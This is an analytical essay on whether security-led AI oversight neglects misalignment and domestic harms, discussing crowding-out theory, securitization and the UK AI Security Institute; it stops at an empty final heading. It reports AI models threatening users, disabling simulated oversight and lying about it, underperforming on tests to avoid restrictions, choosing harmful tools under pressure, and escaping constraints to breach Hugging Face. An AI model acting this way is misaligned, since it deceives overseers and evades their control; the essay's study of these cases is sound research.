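# Would security-led AI oversight neglect misalignment and domestic harms?

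## The question, the harms at stake and the crowding-out argument

Security-led oversight of advanced AI means that a defence, intelligence or security body, or a civilian body with a security mission, sets the priorities. Security bodies exist mainly to counter adversaries such as hostile states, terrorists and criminals, but much of the harm people expect from AI involves no adversary. A system may act in ways that neither its developer nor its user wanted, or it may harm the public through error, bias or intrusion on privacy. Whether an overseer with a security mission would neglect such harms is an open question.

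The question is also practical, because Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, has led federal AI policy since October 2026. He chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described the task force as relying on current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. The UK had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

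The answer may differ for misalignment and domestic harms. An agency staffed by hackers and intelligence analysts might be good at catching AI systems that evade their constraints, yet take no interest in a lender whose credit model gives women lower scores.

### The harms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts that grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A somewhat finer division helps here, because security agencies are concerned with whether someone is causing the harm deliberately.

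**Misuse** is harm that a person does on purpose with an AI system, such as when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam messages.

**Misalignment** means that an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues cite an early version of a leading chatbot that sent a user the message "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", although nobody had designed it to do so.

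An **accident** is harm from a system that simply fails at its job. For example, a chatbot tells a user that a made-up dose of a medicine is safe, and the user takes it. The line between accidents and misalignment is blurry in practice, and Bengio and colleagues classify both as malfunctions.

**Loss of control** is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The clearest small-scale examples come from laboratory tests in which some models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled the simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for much worse cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and they judged in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of this. In July, OpenAI systems escaped their constraints and breached Hugging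 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) links this breach and the similar incidents that followed to the souring mood in Washington. The breach was a temporary loss of control under the wider definition, but not under the narrower one.

**Domestic harms** are harms to a country's own public that don't involve a foreign adversary: consumer harm, discrimination, breaches of civil liberties, and injuries from the government's own programmes. One consumer example is AI companions, apps for emotionally engaging conversation. Some have tens of millions of users. Some studies found that frequent users were lonelier and had less social contact, although Bengio and colleagues call the evidence early and mixed.

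These categories overlap, sometimes in ways that matter for the argument. A domestic scammer both misuses AI and harms consumers, so an agency that looks for culprits will catch that part of domestic harm even if domestic harm isn't its focus. Loss of control can begin with a person who deliberately instructs a system to escape oversight, or with misalignment and no culprit. A hiring model that disfavours older applicants against its developer's wishes is both misaligned and discriminatory.

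### Capability tests and propensity tests

A capability test measures what an AI system can do when someone prompts or pushes it, while a propensity test measures what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Capability tests are mostly enough for misuse, because a human attacker supplies the bad intention and the evaluator needs to know what the system could help the attacker do. Misalignment involves no attacker, so knowing a system's abilities is of little use without also testing how it tends to use them.

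*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) is a test of this second kind. The researchers put language models in simulated workplaces and gave them two tools for the same task, one safe and one harmful. They told the models that either tool would complete the task and warned them against the harmful one. Calls to the safe tool then returned errors while the researchers applied six kinds of pressure, including shortages of time, money and resources. They ran 979 scenarios under each kind of pressure, 5,874 tasks in all, across cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a system copying or spreading itself without human approval).

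Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% for choosing the harmful tool under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers changed only the harmful tool's name, to one that sounded innocent. A model's general capability was largely unrelated to its propensity to choose the harmful tool, so an agency that ran only capability tests could not infer that propensity from the results. The set-up is rather contrived, though, since the safe route always fails, and the models date from 2025. The scores are better evidence that capability is a poor guide to propensity than of how often deployed systems misbehave.

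Propensity tests also bear on discrimination. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system that could allocate responsibilities well but does so unfairly because of a gender or age bias. This is a failure of tendency, since the same system allocates responsibilities well when those factors are absent. The paper extends item response theory, the statistical method behind many school examinations, so that one model covers both abilities and tendencies. On four trial dimensions, including risk aversion, differences in tendency predicted differences in performance between systems of similar ability.

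Capability and propensity tests are both becoming harder to rely on. Bengio and colleagues note that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and that in some experiments models scored lower on capability tests after being told that high scores would trigger restrictions. The problem is arguably worse for propensity tests, because good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

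### The crowding-out argument

Crowding out happens when an organisation puts less effort into one task because it rewards, or hires for, another. Applied to AI, the argument is that agencies follow a core mission, and security missions concern adversaries. Attention, staff and test methods are limited, so on this view harms without an adversary get less of them.

The first premise comes from the political scientist James Q. Wilson. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he drew on studies of organisations as different as the military, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Postal Service to argue that each agency builds its own culture on its critical tasks. In The Regulatory Review's summary of his account, *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), front-line "operators" define the culture through what they do and what they teach newcomers, "managers" absorb political shocks, and "executives" guard the agency's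 turf and autonomy. If Wilson is right, a task that operators do not regard as their real work will struggle, whatever the agency's founding document promises.

But agencies also take orders. According to an essay in Law & Liberty, Wilson himself treats bureaucrats as agents of their political principals, whose competing demands deserve much of the blame when an agency fails. If so, a president or legislature that clearly demanded work on misalignment could get it, and an agency's culture would hinder that work more than prevent it. How much it would hinder the work is an empirical question, and older cases are better evidence than the AI ones, which are at most a couple of years old.

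Officials' statements give the second premise good support. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that failing to be first in AI increases risks, "particularly from our adversaries", according to The Korea Times. The US Justice Department announced an AI task force in November 2026, and The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes its founding memorandum. The memorandum targets misuse by foreign states, transnational criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, so every threat it lists has a culprit.

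The premise leaves out the possibility that the adversary is an AI system. In Sehwag and colleagues' threat model, the "threat actor" is the AI agent itself, and the danger comes from a shortcut it takes under pressure, without malice. An agency used to insiders who go wrong would find this idea familiar. Misalignment might also enter a security mission through securitization, the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures.

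Early evidence from Washington suggests that security-led oversight does not simply neglect misalignment. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force is commissioning a study of AI risk in three areas, one of which is "model control and accountability". The task force also told AI companies to report incidents, and its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Commissioning a study is a small commitment, though, and it may come to little.

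The same list does not name domestic harms such as discrimination and consumer harm. Its other two areas are cybersecurity with critical infrastructure, and biosecurity with dual-use applications. However, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, sits on the task force, and Trump promised that it would reach out to consumers and public interest groups, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

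The third premise, scarcity, seems hard to dispute. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and the time they spend on a cyberattack test is unavailable for other work. The usual remedy for an overloaded agency is to rank some goals above others, but *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that this ranking can itself cause the agency to neglect the rest.

Scarcity does not settle how to divide the work, however. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) examines the reorganisations that followed the Gulf oil spill and the US housing crash, when policy-makers split agencies to sharpen their focus. In its formal model, an agency with several roles does suffer from unclear priorities. It can still do better than two separate agencies if the underlying tasks need coordination, and coordination matters most where unclear priorities do the most damage. The budget is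 also not necessarily fixed, since a security mission may attract money that a safety mission would never have received.

The conclusion of the crowding-out argument is that harms without an adversary get less effort. A defender of security-led oversight can accept all three premises and reply that misuse deserves more. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that misuse and criminal risks, along with risks to information and to critical systems, are already more pronounced than other frontier risks in model capabilities, actual incidents and application settings. If so, an unequal split of effort could be sensible.

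The reply has merit, but incident data overrepresent harms that people notice. Scam victims tend to find out, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that a model scored her down for her age, and a misaligned system that behaves well under observation leaves no incident to record. The damage from neglecting a problem also depends on who else is working on it. A security agency that ignores companion apps does little damage if a competent consumer regulator has the budget to deal with them.

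### The multitask model

Economists have a precise version of the worry about scarce effort. *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a standard set-up in which a "principal", such as an employer, pays an "agent", here a worker and not an AI system. The principal cannot observe the agent's effort, so ties pay to imperfect measures of results. Older versions of the theory gave the agent one task and did not explain why real employment contracts very often specify a fixed wage.

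The puzzle disappears when the agent has several tasks. Paying for measured results still makes the agent work harder, but it also changes how the agent divides effort between tasks. If two tasks compete for the agent's time and only one is easy to measure, strong rewards for that one will draw effort away from the other. The principal may then do best with weak incentives or none. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's well-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may drill pupils for the test at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking.

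*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* lists bureaucratic constraints among the things its model can explain, and the legal scholar Eric Biber applied the idea to government. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), he argues that agencies will systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008) quotes his explanation that a lack of information about a goal means fewer rewards for success on it. His argument applies only if both conditions hold. The weaknesses of propensity tests described above suggest that misalignment is hard to measure, but whether work on it conflicts with work on misuse is a separate question.

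A small example shows why that second condition carries so much weight. The example is the author's own, and the numbers are invented. It leaves out risk and measurement error and keeps only the pull between tasks. Suppose an agency puts effort e1 into misuse and effort e2 into some other harm. Each unit of effort earns it b1 or b2, which one can think of as budget, promotions or praise. The effort costs the agency

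½(e1² + e2²) + g·e1·e2

The number g lies between −1 and 1 and describes how the tasks interact. If g is positive, work on one makes the other more costly, as when both need the same few people. If g is negative, work on one makes the other cheaper, as when both need the same access to models or the same software. The agency chooses the efforts that maximise its rewards minus its costs. At that point one more unit of effort on either task costs exactly what it earns:

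b1 = e1 + g·e2

b2 = e2 + g·e1

Solving the pair for the second effort gives

e2 = (b2 − g·b1) / (1 − g²)

If g = 0.5 and both rewards are 1, effort on the other harm, e2, is 0.67. If the reward for misuse work, b1, rises to 1.5 while the other reward, b2, stays at 1, e2 falls by half, to 0.33. At b1 = 2, e2 reaches zero.

With g = −0.5, the same increase in b1 to 1.5 instead raises effort on the other harm, from 2 to 2.33. Sharing can even lead the agency to work on a task that earns nothing. With b2 = 0 and b1 = 1, it still puts 0.67 into that task, because the work is easier to do alongside the rest.

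The example shows only that the result depends on whether two tasks compete for the same resources or share them. Work on misuse and work on misalignment may share them, since both need early access to unreleased models, secure places to run them, and staff who understand how an AI agent might break into a network. Sehwag and colleagues also chose three of their four test domains from the standard list of misuse worries. But the two may also compete, because a propensity test differs from a capability test and the same scarce specialists would have to build both.

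The overlap between work on misuse and work on discrimination looks smaller. Someone who studies a biased hiring model needs employment records, knowledge of civil-rights law and contact with the people it turned down, and a cyber unit has little of that. Propensity measurement might be one shared tool, if an agency chose to build it for both purposes.

### What would count as evidence

Answering these questions for real agencies, whether AI institutes or comparable older bodies, takes several kinds of evidence, none of which is enough alone.

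An agency's remit is the easiest evidence to find. A statute, charter or executive order may name a harm, omit it or exclude it. Omission is weak evidence, because agencies work on harms their charters don't mention and ignore some that they do mention. Spending and staffing are better evidence because they commit the agency's limited resources. If the budget for misalignment research shrank while the cyber budget grew, or if bias specialists left and weren't replaced, that would suggest competition. If the whole budget triples, though, a harm's share may fall while the effort on it rises.

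Published output, such as test results, guidance and research papers, shows what staff spend their time on. Security bodies classify much of their work, so they may do a good deal that the public record doesn't show. An agency's actions, such as delaying a release, making a company fix a fault, fining someone or completing an investigation, are the hardest evidence to fake.

The next step is to compare the outcome with what would have happened anyway, which is where claims about crowding out most often fail. For example, the 2026 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report is narrower than the 2025 edition and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The UK AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat, but the writing team had full discretion over the content. The omissions are weak evidence of security-led neglect, because the team explains that the narrower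 scope complements other assessments, including the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

Showing crowding out in a case like that requires some sign that the topics would have stayed in under a different host. For a government agency, researchers could compare its record before it had a security mission, or look at a similar agency that never had one. A change of government can confound the first comparison, because a new administration that prefers security may also care less about discrimination, and would have cut that work whoever was in charge of AI.

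## Securitization theory applied to AI misalignment

The crowding-out argument is about how an agency with a given mission will direct its effort. Securitization theory is about an earlier stage, when politicians and officials turn some issues into security matters and leave others to ordinary politics. That stage matters here because misalignment is not part of a traditional security mission until someone adds it.

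### The Copenhagen School account

Securitization theory comes from the Copenhagen School of international relations scholars. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is their main statement of it. In their account, a "securitizing actor", usually a political leader, presents something as a threat to the survival of a "referent object", the thing that needs protection, which is traditionally the state. The actor then claims the right to take exceptional measures that the normal rules would forbid, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The claim succeeds only if an audience, such as the legislature or the public, accepts it.

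Suppose an interior minister says that foreign hackers could bring down the country's power grid, and asks parliament to let her inspect private networks without warrants. She is the securitizing actor, the country is the referent object, parliament is the audience and the inspections are the exceptional measure. If parliament refuses, she has made only a "securitizing move", as a textbook chapter from E-International Relations explains.

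On this account, the size of a harm does not decide whether people treat it as a security issue. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay by Gideon Futerman that applies the theory to AI, compares two cases. If a country built a coal power station near its border and the pollution killed ten people a year in the country next door, nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the power station. If the first country instead fired a missile that killed five people, the neighbour might consider bombing the launch site. Futerman uses the example to show that societies construct security issues, but it also shows how much intention matters. A misaligned AI system is more like the power station than the missile, at least from the developer's side.

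The Copenhagen School saw security "as a negative, as a failure" of normal politics, in a passage quoted by E-International Relations. Its reasons, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), were that security language puts the state at the centre and can lead to escalating responses outside legal and political constraints. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) proposes returning issues to ordinary political bargaining where possible. Other theorists are less wary. Rita Floyd, for example, has worked out when securitization is morally permissible, according to the *Symposium introduction* to a discussion of her book.

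Being on the security agenda therefore does not automatically help an issue. A security agency could neglect misalignment by ignoring it, or it could take misalignment up but choose the wrong measures because it looks for an enemy behind the problem.

### Riskification

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that the theory needed a separate category, riskification, for dangers that leaders treat as risks. Securitization deals with direct causes of harm, such as an invading army, while riskification deals with the conditions that make harm possible and leads to long-term precaution instead of emergency action. The table adapts a comparison from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, who took it from research on climate adaptation. Their comparison does not include the last row, on misalignment.

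| | Securitization | Riskification | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | Direct harm to something whose survival matters | Conditions that could lead to harm | An issue that policy can adjust |
| The aim | Defend against an external threat | Improve governance and resilience | Get the most benefit overall |
| What it justifies | Secrecy, unconstrained action | Precautions, safety margins | Trade-offs with other goods |
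| Possible response to misalignment | Emergency powers to seize or shut down a system | Required tests and limits on autonomy before release | Liability rules, weighed against their cost to industry |

Misalignment easily meets one requirement of securitization, because prominent people already call AI an existential danger. A 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has spoken of the "existential threat" from AI's "runaway development", as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports.

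Otherwise, securitization theory fits misalignment poorly. It assumes an external threat, but a misaligned American model comes from an American company, and the government may be relying on that same company to stay ahead of China. Strikes, sanctions and foreign surveillance do little to fix a flawed training process. The solution may well be restraint, such as delaying a release or not training a system at all, and the country's own firms would bear the cost.

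Riskification suits misalignment better. The conditions that make harm possible might include training that rewards a model for appearing to succeed, weak monitoring, and commercial pressure to release early. An overseer can manage these conditions, though it can't defeat them. However, anyone who expects loss of control to be sudden and irreversible may find long-term management too slow. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that risk-based security can create a permanent, diffuse sense of insecurity.

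Calling a danger existential doesn't commit a government to emergency action, either. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, an analysis of climate politics, found that apocalyptic language rarely led to exceptional measures and mostly accompanied piecemeal, technocratic risk management. Similar language about AI could have the same result, which readers who agree with Corry would welcome more than those who want emergency action.

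The theory also gives a reason to expect different treatment for misalignment and domestic harms. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies securitization theory to artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most tasks), predicts that everyday fields will resist securitization because people's direct experience of them competes with claims that they are a security threat. Abstract dangers face less resistance. If so, misalignment should be easier to move onto a security agenda than biased lending or companion apps. But a rival state should also be easier to present as a threat, because most voters have no direct experience of that danger either.

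Returning everything to ordinary politics would not obviously suit both kinds of harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* criticises existing AI regulation for covering consumer safety, non-discrimination and privacy piecemeal while failing to address the existential threat. On that reading, domestic harms had received some attention through ordinary politics by early 2025, but misalignment had received little.

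### Two earlier issues without an enemy

Environmental decline is a useful test of applying security language to a problem that nobody intends. In the late 1980s Jessica Tuchman Mathews and others proposed widening national security to include it, and CNAS's *Reading Old Magazines* (2009) describes the debate that followed. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued against the idea in the journal *Millennium* in 1990, and published a shorter version of his argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991.

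Deudney argued that environmental damage and organised violence have little in common. Many things, such as disease and accidents, kill people without threatening security. The perpetrators and victims of pollution are often in the same country, and its causes and solutions are not especially national. Violence is highly intentional, while pollution is a side effect of other activities. Military organisations are secretive, hierarchical and centralised, whereas environmental protection depends on changes to ordinary activities such as farming and building.

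He also doubted that the urgency created by a security frame would last. Crises call for quick resolution and the public loses patience, so governments turn to crash programmes. He cited the synthetic-fuels programme that followed the energy crisis of the 1970s as a costly example of little use. He worried too that a security frame would misplace blame. In environmental matters the enemy is "we" and not "they", yet Americans might become angrier about deforestation in Brazil than about their own.

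Much of this carries over to misalignment. Developers do not want it, and an American system may well harm Americans first. A security frame could also lead officials to worry more about Chinese models going wrong than about American ones. Deudney's point about organisations carries over less well, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a small, secretive agency could plausibly oversee them. His point applies much more strongly to discrimination, because thousands of employers and lenders use automated systems, and the people affected need to see and challenge the decisions.

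The historical evidence is mixed. Deudney himself noted that Congress had adopted a $200 million proposal to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research, so security language was already attracting resources. But Marc Levy, whose view The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* reports, thought the US response to ozone depletion in the late 1980s may have worked so well because officials treated the problem as a public health and chemical hazard. *Against Aschenbrenner*, however, lists the ozone hole among the partial successes of framing a danger as a threat to all humanity. Both could be right if scientists warned of a threat to humanity and officials then wrote rules for a health and chemical hazard.

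HIV/AIDS is a closer parallel in one respect, because the UN Security Council had taken it up by 2000. In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), Stefan Elbe weighed the benefits and dangers of treating the disease as a security issue. Doing so could bring attention and money, but it could also shift the response from civil society to military and intelligence organisations with the power to override patients' civil liberties. States could prioritise funding for their elites and armed forces, since these groups matter most for security. Portraying the illness as an overwhelming threat would also undo efforts to treat people with HIV as normal members of society. Elbe thought that securitization theory could not resolve this dilemma, but that awareness of the dilemma might help policymakers reduce the dangers.

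Later work partly supports each side. *The HIV-AIDS national security nexus*, a thesis, found clear benefits where policymakers framed the disease as a direct threat to national security and prioritized it, with Uganda and Thailand as early examples. But Rushton doubts that HIV/AIDS was ever fully securitized at the UN, where security did not become the dominant way of discussing it. If he is right, the UN record is weak evidence of what a fully security-led response would have done.

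The case suggests that, even with plenty of money for misalignment, a security-led AI overseer might go wrong by protecting military and intelligence systems from misaligned agents first and leaving hospitals and schools until later. This ordering would not be visible in the agency's total spending on misalignment. The response could also cause domestic harm, because closely monitoring AI agents can involve closely monitoring the people who use them.

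### National survival and human survival

So far the referent object has mostly been the state. In later work Buzan and Wæver described "macrosecuritization", in which the object is larger than a state, such as a civilisation or humanity. People who claim that AI endangers the nation usually identify a rival state as the threat, while those who claim that it endangers humanity can identify the technology itself.

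National securitization supports a race for the lead in AI, military uses, export controls and secrecy. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Humanity-wide securitization instead supports mutual restraint, such as a moratorium or a single international project. US officials and experts have used both kinds of language. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes warnings about the end of humanity alongside warnings about misuse by foreign adversaries and terrorists.

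Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which Futerman criticizes, is a clear example of national securitization. Futerman counts 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity" in it. He argues that the national frame puts supremacy ahead of safety and rules out most ways of slowing down, unless people come to see the AI itself as the threat.

His evidence comes from Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied ten possible threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) warned that a national security frame could worsen such threats. Sears's later dissertation found that whether states took exceptional action to protect humanity depended largely on consensus or rivalry among the great powers, according to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*. But rivalry would probably lead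 states both to frame threats in national terms and to fail to cooperate, so the finding doesn't show that the frame itself worsens the threats.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are less pessimistic about national securitization. If the US government made AI companies protect their model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) so that China could not copy them, the motive would be competitive, but the measure would also keep dangerous models from criminals. States likewise gave up biological weapons for national reasons and only later negotiated a treaty. Loss of control endangers individual states as well as humanity, so a government could act against it out of self-interest. But if governments care most about beating a rival, they may take less care, and in the extreme case one might strike another's data centres.

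Their evidence on who uses which language supports the idea that an agency's mission matters. They coded 25 US texts from before 2025. In an interim report by the National Security Commission on AI, 10.67% of the coded passages concerned militarization and 3.34% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. They acknowledge that party politics may explain some of the gap, because most of the threat-centred texts date from Trump's first term.

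Another of their counts bears more directly on misalignment. The code "control" appeared with "risk" 106 times and with "threat" only 14 times, whereas "security" appeared with them 145 and 90 times. This fits the idea that people discuss control problems in Corry's language of risk, but only loosely, since "control" may also cover government controls on technology.

Governments can also use the same words without seeing the same threat. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped which terms appear near each other in EU, US and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was closest to health in the EU texts, robustness in the US texts and stability in the Chinese texts. An international agreement on "AI safety" might therefore not be about misalignment. The most influential terms in the US texts were domestic, including education, employment and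 finance. But the US texts include Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so they are a poor guide to current US priorities.

### The AI system as the adversary

Like Sehwag and colleagues, other writers treat the AI system as the adversary, which gives defenders of security-led oversight a reply to the claim that misalignment has no enemy. Futerman observes that people who frame AI as a danger to humanity typically cast superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as the threatening "Other". National security writers can do the same. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists loss of control as a national security concern beside strategic competition and terrorism, and uses "unleashed AI agents" as a subheading.

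A more modest version treats the system as an insider threat, like an employee who abuses legitimate access. Much of the comparison holds, since an AI agent inside a company may have passwords, know how the monitoring works and conceal what it does. Security staff already respond to insider threats with minimal access, detailed logs and a second person's approval for risky actions. They can use these measures without knowing the insider's motives, which helps because nobody knows whether a model has any. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents hacked real organisations made the comparison easier to accept.

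The insider-threat comparison fails on causes and remedies. A company can dismiss a dishonest employee, but every copy of a misaligned model has the same fault, and the next model may inherit it if the training doesn't change. Arrest and punishment have no obvious equivalent for a model. An insider-threat team also assumes that the organisation wants the insider there, so it would tend to recommend tighter monitoring when the better answer might be not to deploy the system.

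Blaming the AI can also deflect responsibility from its maker. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that talk of "rogue" AI after the Hugging Face breach presented OpenAI's security failures as unpredictable quirks of its models, when they should have been treated as matters of corporate responsibility, product safety and cybersecurity law. The paper is a broad attack on "techno-capitalism", but this point doesn't depend on the rest of it. It also doesn't entirely defeat the insider comparison, because the law often holds employers responsible for what their staff do at work, and an overseer could likewise distrust the model and still penalise the company.

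Comparing misaligned AI to an insider threat helps only with misalignment that looks like misconduct. A hiring model that marks down older applicants doesn't hide anything or exceed its access, so insider monitoring would not flag it.

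## The UK AI Security Institute since its 2025 renaming

The UK's AI Safety Institute is a good test of these arguments because ministers gave a security mission to an existing body. Readers can compare what it published before and after it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AI systems also changed a great deal over that period, which complicates the comparison, but the public record is long enough to check several claims that critics and ministers made at the time.

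### The 2023 remit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in October 2023. Computer Weekly reported his promise that it would explore all the risks of AI, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". A month later the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute, published *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced models, do research and share information. It would not regulate companies or decide whether they could release a model.

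DSIT planned early tests of capabilities that help malicious people, the strength of a model's safeguards, societal impacts and loss of control. Under societal impacts it listed psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. Under loss of control it listed the ability to deceive human operators, to replicate autonomously and to adapt when people try to intervene. DSIT mentioned "tendencies" as well as abilities under loss of control, so the plan included propensity tests from the start.

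Bias had a clear but modest place in this plan. DSIT also suggested that the institute might develop techniques for finding bias in training data. But the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, from the same period, said that existing international and domestic processes were the best way to address bias, misinformation and mass automation. That paper was about the Bletchley summit, not the institute, but it suggests that the government of the day already saw bias as mainly for others to address.

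### The February 2025 change

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology. Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications". His examples were AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, hack into computer systems, commit fraud or sexually abuse children. He had also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and domestic security.

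Kyle wrote that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said his department was dealing with those issues through its work on AI assurance (checking that systems are safe and responsible to use) and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination.

Kyle raised misalignment near the end of the letter. He cited the 2025 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report for the possibility that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and wrote that the government must not ignore them. The UK government's press release on the day of the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, contained no such warning. There, Kyle spoke only of protecting people from "those who would look to use AI" against the country's institutions and way of life.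 This is close to the standard securitizing move described in the previous section, with a threatened country and a hostile outsider, and it largely left out systems that go wrong by themselves.

### Critics and defenders

Some observers concluded that the institute had dropped misalignment. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the institute no longer appeared to focus on the potential for AI "running amok" and had stopped monitoring societal risks. He connected the change to a wider UK effort to fall into line with the Trump administration. That same week, the UK had joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration from an AI summit in Paris.

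Others were mainly concerned about bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body. He objected that the government had "explicitly cut" bias from the AI Security Institute's scope after promising that the institute would tackle such harms. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He argued that security and transparency support each other, and that a government that stops asking what data companies use for training leaves those decisions to the companies.

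Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research group, worried instead that the UK institute could fail at security itself. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that it might examine the use of frontier models in defence, since those models have security weaknesses. But she feared that it would do so superficially and declare the systems fit for use too early, and she wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships.

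Ministers and officials replied that little was changing. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security". A DSIT spokesperson told UKTN, a technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) presented the new name as a better description of what the team had always done.

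The institute's leadership later gave a different account in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), which described a shift that year to "a clearer, more focused remit". Kyle and Beaumont could both be right if the institute narrowed its remit by dropping work it had barely started.

### Money, staff and leadership

The institute has had stable funding since the renaming. In June 2026 it put its budget at £66 million a year. The government's 2025 Spending Review allocated it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and DSIT planned to spread this as £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26, a cut of about 9% before inflation. The UK case therefore gives only limited support to the claim that a security mission brings in money, although a settlement running to 2030 is valuable to an organisation that hires researchers away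 from AI companies. The institute is also well funded by international standards. In July 2026 it had almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The institute's staff has grown much more than one would expect from its budget figures. It had two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 by that May (AI Safety Institute, 2024). By 2026 it had over 100 technical staff. This growth makes it easier to add security work without taking people off other topics, but these figures don't show how the institute divides money or people between risks.

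The institute's leadership moved closer to the intelligence services, at least for a while. Oliver Ilott, a founding director, became head of AI at DSIT in August 2025 and kept responsibility for the institute, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, replaced him as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the appointment as cementing the focus on national security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, described it as a step towards security and defence and "away from safety".

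Beaumont left in August 2026, after about a year, to return to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur, then joined the institute's leadership, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, had been head of safety in the taskforce that preceded the institute and later led its research unit, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. The scientific leadership barely changed. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, both joined before the renaming and were still in post in June 2026.

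In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, it now sits alongside the teams responsible for AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services. Ministers could have sent it to the Home Office or the Ministry of Defence if they had wanted a pure security agency. Being grouped with teams whose mission is to spread AI might also put pressure on the institute.

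### Counting the published work

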